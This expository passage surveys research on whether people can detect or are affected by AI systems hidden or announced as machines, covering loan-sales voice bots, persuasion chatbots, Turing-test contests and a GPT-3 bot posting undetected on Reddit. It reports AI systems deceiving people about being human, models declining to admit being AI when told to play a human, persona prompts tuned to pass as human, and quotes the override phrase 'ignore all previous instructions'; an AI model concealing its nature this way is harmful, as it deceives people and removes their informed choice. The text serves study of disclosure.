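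The detection scores are harder to apply to bots that use language models. The workers who caught 24% of the newer bots in 2017 were looking at accounts that mostly recycled other people's words. A language model can write original posts for each account in a consistent style, which removes one reason for suspicion. It can also reword the same message a thousand times, so a search for copied text would find less. Shared timing could still expose a group of accounts that all promote one person within minutes of each other, but an operator can spread the posts out.

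Language models also weaken the practical distinction between a bot network and a staffed operation. The Internet Research Agency needed writers because the software of its day couldn't sustain an argument about politics. Language models can, and in a later experiment on Reddit, University of Zurich researchers used them to reply to people who didn't know they were debating a machine.

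## The same machine announced or concealed, 2016–2026

Few of the cases so far show how the conversations would have gone if people had known from the start that they were talking to a program. Finding out requires an experiment that uses the same bot throughout and varies only whether people are told it is a bot. Researchers began running such experiments in the late 2010s, when bots could do paid work such as telephoning customers.

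### Jill Watson and Google Duplex

In spring 2016 Ashok Goel, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had a program answer questions alongside the human teaching assistants in the forum of an online course on artificial intelligence. The program, named Jill Watson after the IBM software behind it, handled routine questions about assignments and posted an answer only when it calculated at least 97% confidence. At the end of the term, Goel told the roughly 300 students that Jill was a program. At least one had already suggested it might be, reasoning that a course on artificial intelligence was a likely place to find one. In Street's terms this was an informed guess, because it drew on the setting.

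A correct answer about an assignment is just as useful from a program, so the students probably lost little by not knowing. Google Duplex caused much more anger. In May 2018, Google demonstrated the system telephoning businesses to book haircuts and restaurant tables, with human-like pauses and "uh-huhs" (Digital Trends, *Before Google’s lifelike Duplex A.I., these chatbots paved the way*, 2018). The people who answered had not been warned and had not chosen to use the system. Critics called it deceitful or even horrifying (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, 2019). Within days Google said that Duplex would identify itself, but it was unclear whether people would still deal with it once it did.

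### Selling loans by telephone

The best-known evidence on that question is an experiment in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice bot. Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, describes the company as an online lender in Asia. The customers had repaid 11 of the 12 monthly instalments on a loan, and the caller offered to renew it with a promotion that expired in 24 hours.

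Of the six groups of customers, one heard from the company's best callers, one from its weakest, who were inexperienced, and four from the same bot. The bot never disclosed what it was to one of these four groups. It told the others at the start of the call, at the end of the conversation, or after the customer had decided. Leeuwis reports that 97% of the bot's customers did not notice it was a machine. Without disclosure, the bot sold as well as the best callers and four times as well as the weakest. Disclosure at the start cut its purchase rate by 79.7%, to about the level of the weakest callers.

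More than 56% of customers hung up after the early disclosure, which explains part of the fall in sales. If the rest had bought as readily as customers in the undisclosed group, sales would have fallen by only a little over half, so they must have bought less than half as often. Luo and colleagues found that they were curt with the bot and rated it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its sales script was the same.

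Disclosure after the customer's decision preserved most of the sales because it came too late to affect that decision, so it didn't help the customer choose either. Early disclosure hurt sales less among customers who had used other AI products. This effect may shrink as such products spread, though these customers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Truck drivers and a bot that said "um"

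Disclosure had a much smaller effect when the bot was offering work. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan had a freight platform's voice bot call 11,000 truck drivers about loads. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot lowered the probability of a response by around 11%. The drivers used the platform to find loads, so they had a reason to listen that borrowers hearing a sales pitch did not. But responding is also a much smaller commitment than taking out a loan, so the two percentages measure different things.

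Xu, Dai and Yan also gave the bot interjections and filler words, similar to those Duplex had been criticized for. These raised the response rate by over 5.6% and the share of drivers who intended to accept an order by over 10.1%. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an account from Xu's business school, reports that the improvement was similar whether or not the bot had disclosed its identity, so the benefit of human-sounding speech did not depend on deceiving drivers.

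### A game of trust with true and false labels

Many things influence a sales call, such as the voice, the offer and the customer's mood. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues removed nearly all of them by having people play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual textbook version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each score less than two cooperators. Repeated play makes cooperation more attractive because each player can punish the other's defections in later rounds.

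The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. Roughly half of each group received accurate information about their partner and the rest received false information, so some people played a human they thought was a bot. The bot used an algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, a gap that arose mostly because cooperation between humans declined over time. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. This was also true when the partner was a human labelled as a bot, so the label caused the drop rather than the partner's play. Bots taken for humans drew more cooperation than real humans did, while openly declared bots drew less until late in the game, when cooperation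 between humans had fallen to the same level.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even among participants whose partners had made the same moves. The distrust also affected how the bot played. Its algorithm, S++, keeps a running "aspiration level", a target payoff that starts at the value of mutual cooperation and falls when the partner defects. As the level falls, S++ becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Participants defected more against declared bots, so those bots' aspiration levels fell further.

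Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call the participants' behaviour prejudice. A more charitable explanation is that cheating a program takes nothing from another person. But participants who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so distrusting the bot probably lowered their own earnings. When the researchers told another 190 people that participants tended to do better if they treated the bot like a human, they behaved much like those who had not been told.

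The researchers therefore asked whether society might accept hidden bots for the sake of better results. They compared this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but acknowledged that blind auditions also make hiring fairer, whereas nobody owes fairness to a bot. Consent is also difficult, because a bot can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. People would have to agree to a general policy beforehand. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher on the ethics of data and AI, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

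### Koko and messages of support

Many people receiving emotional support would want to know if a machine helped write the messages. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of Koko, an online service where people send each other supportive messages, announced that Koko had used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. Volunteers could have the model draft a message, then edit it or send it as it was. A person approved each message, so this was not an undisclosed bot, but it raised the same question of whether recipients knew a machine was involved.

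Morris reported that recipients rated messages written with GPT-3 more highly than messages people wrote alone. Koko still withdrew the feature because, by his account, it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped. He wrote that simulated empathy felt "weird, empty".

Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris answered that the volunteers had chosen to use the feature and that the messages carried a note about the bot's role. If so, recipients could have known about the bot when they gave the high ratings, and it is unclear what they learned later that changed their minds. Perhaps many overlooked the note or did not understand it. Morris's announcement did not compare recipients who knew with those who did not, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments with loans and games.

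### Labels on persuasive messages

A person can find an argument convincing without trusting whoever made it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

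On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about 1 point less among readers shown the AI label than among those shown the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Participants had noticed the labels, since 94.6% of those shown the AI label and 89.3% of those shown the human label believed them.

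The experiment can't rule out a small effect. Its 95% confidence interval includes the AI label lowering persuasion by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, almost a third of the average effect. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views so that any effect of the label would be easiest to detect.

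Earlier research looks less consistent. In one experiment covered by the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another, revealing AI authorship lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their intention to use its advice. People may think less of a source and still adopt its view, so these results are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured how far opinions moved rather than how persuasive people thought a message was.

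A bot that joined online discussions to suggest missing arguments gave a similar result. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that participants raised about as many different arguments when the bot was labeled as AI as when it appeared without the label, as a moderator or another participant.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with language models, which were mostly instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

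The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. Adapting arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under others.

These experiments varied the models, their training and their instructions, but did not compare an announced bot with a concealed one. Judging from a later experiment with the same procedure, the participants probably knew they were talking to a bot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults converse with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support rose by 12.6 points without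 the label and 13.1 with it, and the researchers could rule out a labelling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

This is good evidence that people can know they are talking to an AI and still change their minds. But the study barely tested concealment, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

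Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a test of concealment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in which a language model tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. The model was similarly persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Together with the result from Gallegos and colleagues, this suggests that knowing they are talking to a machine does little to protect people from its arguments.

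### Warning people about the bot's purpose

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to hide its aim. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so they had not simply lost interest. They also reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. All three groups had been told that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the card reduced the bot's influence even though participants already had a hint of its purpose.

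A more general warning seems to work too. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on attitudes by an estimated 48%. The average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, partly because the chatbot in the larger experiment had little effect even without a warning. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. The warning did not noticeably lower trust in AI in general, so it had not simply made people suspicious of everything a chatbot told them.

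But describing a chatbot's tendencies does not always weaken its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them and took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants, by contrast, faced a chatbot that argued against their position. A warning may be easier to act on when it gives people a reason to keep their existing opinion, though neither experiment tested this.

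### Why an announcement stops a sale but not an argument

The experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest, because an announcement meant different things in each.

| Experiment | What people believed without an AI label | Effect of announcing an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 97% did not notice a machine | Purchases fell by about 80% |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | The researchers told them the partner was human | Cooperation fell by about 10 points |
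| Gallegos and colleagues | 39% thought the author human, 31% AI, the rest unsure | No significant change in persuasion |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | At least 98% said it was an AI | No meaningful change in persuasion |

The label could hardly affect Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, who already knew what it disclosed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues did not know who had written an unlabelled message, and the label still made no clear difference.

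The kind of decision probably matters more. Readers can weigh an argument for paying college athletes without relying on its author to do anything. But a player in the prisoner's dilemma has to predict what the partner will do next, and a borrower may want to know whether the caller understands the loan and will deal with problems later. A sense of obligation may matter too. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people break promises to computers more easily than promises to humans. That could help explain why *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found AI callers substantially worse than humans at getting people to repay overdue debts. However, that experiment compared AI callers with human callers, not announced AI with concealed AI.

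Participants in the persuasion experiments also had less freedom to leave. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and Orchinik and Rand required three. The borrowers could hang up, and most did when the bot announced itself. In ordinary life, an AI label might greatly reduce a political bot's influence by discouraging people from talking to it, even if the bot remains just as persuasive to those who stay. None of the persuasion experiments measured this effect.

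### What a bot's owner gains by hiding it

A company selling by telephone has an incentive not to disclose its bot early, because a competitor that doesn't would make the sales instead. Leeuwis therefore advises marketers not to reveal a bot at the start of a sales conversation. In a 2020 announcement from Temple University's Fox School of Business, Luo said that "disclosed chatbots are not going anywhere currently". The incentive isn't universal, since *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing ChatGPT's part in writing advertisements improved consumers' responses. The truck company could also recover much of what it lost by disclosing if it made the bot sound more natural.

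Hiding a bot is also technically easy. Gausen and colleagues tested whether language models disclose that they are AI when asked, using 7,000 text exchanges and 42,000 voice tests. Many models usually did under ordinary instructions, but they did so much less often when told to play a human character, and almost never when told not to disclose it.

Passing as human can make a political bot less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, people rated it as more human-like, but it became about 4 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had trained against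 it. A bot posing as a person would have to write at a similar speed and length or risk exposure.

That loss may be worth accepting where people would refuse to talk to a known machine. An announced bot might have no audience in a forum meant for people, such as the one where the Zurich researchers placed their bots. Where people are already happy to chat with an AI, a campaign has little to gain from hiding the machine and much more from hiding its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the purpose halved the chatbot's effect and made people more willing to punish the campaign behind it.

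## Tests in which judges know a machine may be present, 1991–2026

In the tests that Alan Turing inspired, judges know that a machine may be present and are asked to identify it, so the results show how well people detect machines when they are trying to. The borrowers whom a voice bot telephoned about loans, by contrast, had no reason to wonder whether the caller was a machine.

### Turing's game and its two formats

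Turing, a British mathematician, proposed his imitation game in 1950. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026), an article about machines that imitate particular individuals, points out that this comparison was Turing's criterion. He separately predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Some contest organisers have nonetheless used this prediction as a pass mark, so that a program passes if it fools 30% of the judges.

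In 1952 Turing suggested another version, in which a jury questions a single partner and decides whether it is a machine. This changes what a score means. A judge with one partner can lean towards "human" every time, whereas a judge who knows that exactly one of two partners is a machine cannot. Guessing between two partners gives 50%, and the share of correct choices converts directly into d′:

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

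Choosing between two partners is also easier because the judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of with a general idea of what people are like. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would be right about 69% of the time when judging one partner at a time and 76% of the time when choosing between two.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test and a smaller prize for the best entry in each year's contest. At the first contest, in Boston in 1991, ten judges spent about fourteen minutes at each of several terminals, conversing with either a program or a volunteer. The judges had to keep to each terminal's single topic, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare's plays.

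A few judges mistook programs for people. At least one also mistook Cynthia Clay, a writer answering questions about Shakespeare, for a program because they thought no human would know so much about him.

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who refereed the contest, asked the winning programmer for questions that would expose his own program. Every question the programmer suggested would have broken the rules. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The programmer's answer supports this criticism because the topic rule excluded the questions most likely to expose a program. Colby's interviews with PARRY had also kept out such questions by not mentioning a computer.

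From 2004, judges talked to a program and a person at the same time. Five programs took part in 2008. Each fooled at least one of the 12 judges (Strickland 2008, *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*), and the best fooled three (*Man or Computer?*, Smithsonian magazine). Fooling one more judge would have put the best program above the 30% mark. But 3 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%, so neither passing nor missing the mark would have meant much.

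Brian Christian, who wrote the Smithsonian article, was one of the humans in the 2009 contest. He filled his replies with personal details and paid attention to style as well as content. The judges recognised him as human more easily than they did any other volunteer, which won him the title of "Most Human Human". Chatbots of the time often assembled replies from fragments of stored conversations, so their replies made sense individually but did not fit together. One told Christian both that it was happily married and that it was still looking for love.

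### Eugene Goostman, aged thirteen

At a contest held by the University of Reading at the Royal Society in London in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, according to *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test.

One objection to the claim that Goostman passed is that the organizers treated Turing's prediction as a pass mark. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) calls this a misinterpretation, following the philosopher Jack Copeland. To pass by Turing's own criterion, Goostman would have had to fool the judges as often as a man pretending to be a woman does.

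Critics also objected to the persona. Goostman played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which gave judges an excuse for his poor grammar and ignorance. Ivana's poor English had made Epstein more forgiving in the same way. The persona greatly reduced what the program had to be able to do, though it didn't break the rules of a game about deception, and the judges had been warned and could have discounted it. Goostman's score is therefore better evidence of how much judges will excuse in a foreign child than of how well the program could converse. In several tests from 2023 onwards, judges took ELIZA for a human 22% or 23% of the time, which is not very far below Goostman's score, although the formats differed.

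### Language models judged one at a time

The Israeli company AI21 Labs released "Human or Not?", a free online game, in 2023, and over 1.5 million people played it in its first month. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes, in messages of up to 100 characters, then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each had a persona with a name, job, city and writing style, which might include slang and spelling mistakes. The software delayed the bots' replies to imitate typing and gave some bots local news and weather. Some bots left the chat if a player was offensive.

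Players correctly identified 60% of the bots and 73% of the humans. This gives a d′ of about 0.87, which means they could tell the two apart moderately well, even in two minutes. Jannai and colleagues describe 60% as not much higher than chance, but players leaned towards answering "human", so guessing alone would have caught fewer than half of the bots.

The title of Jones and Bergen's 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, has a similar problem. In this test from the University of California San Diego, 500 participants each talked to one partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and real humans 67%. They could therefore distinguish GPT-4 from people, though only slightly (a d′ of about 0.34, compared with 1.2 for ELIZA).

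Judges of social media accounts have more to read but can't always question whoever is behind them. In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), researchers at the University of Notre Dame had people and bots discuss politics on a private copy of Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They ran three four-day rounds, each with a different language model playing the same ten personas. Participants knew some accounts were bots but not how many, and they correctly identified only 42% of accounts.

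The combined percentage is hard to interpret, though it looks worse than guessing, and the comparison between bots is more informative. The choice of persona affected detection much more than the choice of model. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* reports that two of the least detected personas were women who shared political opinions and were organised and capable of strategic thinking. Unlike the persona Goostman's makers had chosen, these had no obvious excuse for mistakes.

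### Choosing between a person and a language model

Jones and Bergen then used the three-party format, which is harder for the machine, in a study they first circulated in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge held two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which partner was human.

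Every language model received the game's instructions and recent news, and was told to convince the judge that it was human. Some were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts, so the test shows what a selected prompt could do rather than an average one.

| Machine | Students chose it as the human | Prolific participants chose it as the human | Overall |
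|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's score is an important check on the judges, because ELIZA too would have scored about 50% if they had been guessing or not paying attention. Its low score also fits Humphrys's view that MGonz fooled people largely because they did not expect a program, since over three-quarters of the warned judges picked the human over a similar program.

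The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. The prompt therefore seemed like a weak point, because somebody had to write it. In a later test in Finland, a newer model wrote its own prompt.

The students did better than the Prolific participants against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students could ask about slang or lunch spots on campus, which a fellow student would know. But the students did better with nearly every line of questioning, so shared knowledge may not fully explain the difference.

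### Why beating the human is also a difference

A score of 73% is in one sense further from perfect imitation than a score of 50%, because judges would pick a machine as the human half the time if it were indistinguishable from the people it competed with. Someone who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations contained a usable difference that judges interpreted the wrong way. The result corresponds to a d′ of about −0.87.

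Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, the more talkative or amusing one might win most of the time without being any more human. GPT-4.5 played one character in 254 games against many different people, so its score may partly reflect that character's appeal. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human participants would have done as well if they too had pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds.

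This is a fair reply, and it limits how useful the difference is. A judge who knew the result could choose the partner who seemed less human, but would do badly once the machine had a different persona. Someone with only one partner could hardly use the rule. The result does show that judges assessed their partners by a mistaken idea of how people and machines write, which they could in principle correct.

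Llama's 56% is closer to Turing's criterion, but even a score of exactly 50% would not prove that the machine was indistinguishable from a person. Some judges may use a reliable cue while others use a misleading one, so their verdicts cancel out.

### Turing's rules, longer games and newer models

Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite verdict, that GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed, after following Turing's instructions as closely as they could. They set no time limit and kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the games with a machine, because Turing had said the judges should not be experts. They also ran the original game with a man and a woman, and held 37 games of each kind at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Judges identified the man in 43% of the original games and GPT-4-Turbo in 97% of the games with a machine.

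Longer games were no more likely to end in a correct answer, so the time limit may not explain the result, though it is the obvious possible explanation. Only 4 of the 74 games lasted five minutes or less, and games with GPT-4-Turbo took about 14 minutes on average. Jones and Bergen also repeated their own test with 205 people and a fixed time of 15 minutes. Judges chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

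The prompt is a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write in formal language with grammatical errors, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. They also told it to wait before answering, which a model can't do by itself, so fast replies may have revealed that it was a machine unless the chat software added a delay. Jones and Bergen's judges easily identified GPT-4o when it had no persona. Both studies therefore show that an older model with an unsuitable prompt fails, and the rules of the game probably account for little of the gap between their results.

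In May 2026, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen ran a test in Finnish, expecting judges to do better in a language with less training data and a large gap between its formal and spoken forms. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as human (Segersven and Henttonen 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*). It proposed posing as a Finn aged 18 to 35 who sometimes wrote incomplete sentences, forgot details and avoided lists. The researchers added only that it should match the length of the human's answer.

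Of the 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. This suggests that a model no longer needs a researcher to invent its persona. It is less convincing as proof that judges cannot tell the model from a person, because with so few judges the true success rate among those who decided could be anywhere from about a third to over two-thirds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant asked only about five questions while also answering another judge's.

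Judges could still often tell machines from people in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that judges took the best English-language system for a human in 38% of spoken dialogues, compared with 87% for real speakers. That gives a d′ of about 1.4, much higher than for text from models with a good persona. The systems date from around 2025, however, and the result may not hold for those released a year later.

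None of these tests used specialists in detecting AI as judges. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the models. Their 2026 study found that neither such knowledge nor how often judges used chatbots had a consistent effect on accuracy. Judges in that study never learned whether their verdicts were right, which would have made it hard for them to improve. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts and giving judges feedback.

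### What judges asked and what worked

Turing imagined an interrogator asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of conversations and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and in 19% they asked directly whether the partner was human.

The judges who typed something strange, such as random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a command meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions", were the most accurate. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. Language models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love, and the software can supply the weather. But few judges typed nonsense or tried jailbreaks, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether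 these tricks worked or whether skilful judges happened to choose them.

"Human or Not?" had enough players to compare many approaches. The table gives the results for each kind of behaviour in a player's messages, with d′ calculated from the two percentages.

| What the player did | Bots identified | Humans identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 60% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Asked for something AI usually refuses | 64.9% | 74.8% | 1.05 |
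| Used rude or vulgar language | 63.6% | 76.2% | 1.06 |
| Talked about social media trends | 55.4% | 79.7% | 0.97 |
| Was extremely polite | 52.2% | 80.9% | 0.93 |

Players who talked about trends were slightly better than average at telling bots from humans, and caught fewer bots only because they called more partners human. Rude players and those who made forbidden requests were better at identifying both bots and humans. As in Jones and Bergen's test, players chose their own approach, so the differences may come from the players rather than their approaches.

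Detection of bots stayed at about 60% when players asked about personal relationships, religion and opinions, because the bots had invented life stories to draw on. It rose to 68% in conversations about geopolitical conflicts, but without knowing how often these players correctly identified humans, it is unclear whether they were better at recognizing bots or more inclined to suspect that anyone was a bot. Other players switched languages, and some bots understood them perfectly while insisting that they spoke only English. Players also asked for words spelled backwards, which was difficult for models that process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

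Judging partners by their spelling misled players. Those who commented on it identified only 54.7% of bots, because many bots made mistakes on purpose. In Finland, colloquial language misled judges even more. They cited it in 23 of their verdicts on individual answers, always as a sign of a human, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. Asking technical questions about what language models can do worked best there, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. The overall score near 50% thus combined results from a misleading approach and some better ones.

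People reading a discussion they can't join can't use these tricks. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers tried to tell real Reddit conversations from ones that language models had written from a simple prompt without personas. They failed to pick the human conversation in 39% of cases. Many noticed that the artificial conversations were too polite and formal, which adding a persona can fix.

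### People mistaken for machines

When a judge must choose between a human and a machine, every wrong choice also labels a real person a machine. In tests with only one partner, players of "Human or Not?" judged 27% of humans to be bots, and Jones and Bergen's participants misjudged 33% in 2024.

Extremely polite players were especially likely to be mistaken for bots. Partners recognised them as human 69.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for rude players. Some players tried to pass as bots by writing phrases like "As an AI language model", but 75.3% of their partners still recognised them as human. Players who did get mistaken for bots had often copied replies that bots had sent them in earlier games.

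The same expectations helped ELIZA. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges chose it as the human because it was sarcastic, or because they thought an AI would not be so rude. By 2025 people expected a machine to be helpful, so ELIZA's evasive replies no longer seemed like a machine's.

Knowledge has become a more useful sign of a machine than it was when a judge accused Cynthia Clay of being one. Judges in the 2026 study who decided a partner was human because the partner didn't know something tended to be right. But the same reasoning would still count against a person who knew as much about Shakespeare as Clay did.

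### What a warning buys

None of these experiments gave the same bot to warned and unwarned people, so the effect of a warning can only be estimated by comparing different studies. Warned judges searched harder for signs of a machine, asking trick questions and trying to provoke their partners, while Gressel and colleagues' unwarned volunteers mostly dismissed any doubts. Warned people also accused far more humans of being bots.

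The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the machine. These values of d′ are rough, because they pool judges with different habits.

| Machine and test | Judge's task | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Several models with personas, two minutes, 2023 | One partner | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 with a persona, five minutes, 2024 | One partner | 0.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a formal style, no time limit, 2025 | Choice of two | 2.7 |
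| GPT-4.5 without a persona, five minutes, 2026 | Choice of two | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona, five minutes, 2026 | Choice of two | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 with a persona, 15 minutes, 2026 | Choice of two | −0.3 |

Against a model with a well-chosen persona, a warning improved accuracy little or not at all in a short text conversation. Even the positive scores would be of limited use on a real website. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 partners are bots, and that people judge them as accurately as the players of "Human or Not?". They would catch 30 bots and accuse about 257 humans, so roughly one accusation in ten would be right. With the rates for GPT-4 in 2024, about one in fifteen would be right, compared with one in twenty if people made accusations at random.

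Longer contact may help people identify a machine more than an early warning does. After chatting for a week without looking for an AI, nearly all of Gressel and colleagues' volunteers could pick it out once they knew there was one. They did far better than judges who spent five or 15 minutes looking for one. The group was small and the models and personas were different, so time may not be the reason. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several hours, which would also be closer to the length of a real fraud.

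## Undisclosed language models in forums, group chats and calls, 2020–2026

People who came across a language model on a forum could spend days examining it and read everything else it had posted, which a judge in a five-minute test could not do. This helped expose two early bots whose owners let them post far too much. Later bots wrote less often or joined small groups, and most people who answered them seem not to have noticed that they were bots.

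### A post a minute on AskReddit

In autumn 2020 an account called thegentlemetre began answering questions on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with more than 30 million members. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, wrote the replies. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* reports that the account was active for more than a week before anyone realised it was a bot. It wrote about subjects including suicide, and some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes.

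The replies were long, yet Gizmodo noted that some appeared within a minute of the question. One user's post expressing disbelief at this caught the attention of Philip Winston, a writer. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) says the account was posting about once a minute, and that its style reminded Winston of GPT-3 text he had seen. He asked about the account in another part of Reddit, where a user linked the replies to a public tool built on GPT-3.

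Barry had also noticed Julia's speed in 1992 and kept asking her how she typed so fast. Stored phrases could explain her quick, short answers, but not several paragraphs about a question asked a minute earlier. Even so, it took someone who already knew GPT-3's writing to identify the program.

The upvotes are weak evidence that readers thought a person wrote the replies. Most voters probably saw one reply among hundreds and had no reason to wonder who wrote it. The main clue was how often the account posted, and its owner could have removed that clue by posting less.

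### The 4chan poster from the Seychelles

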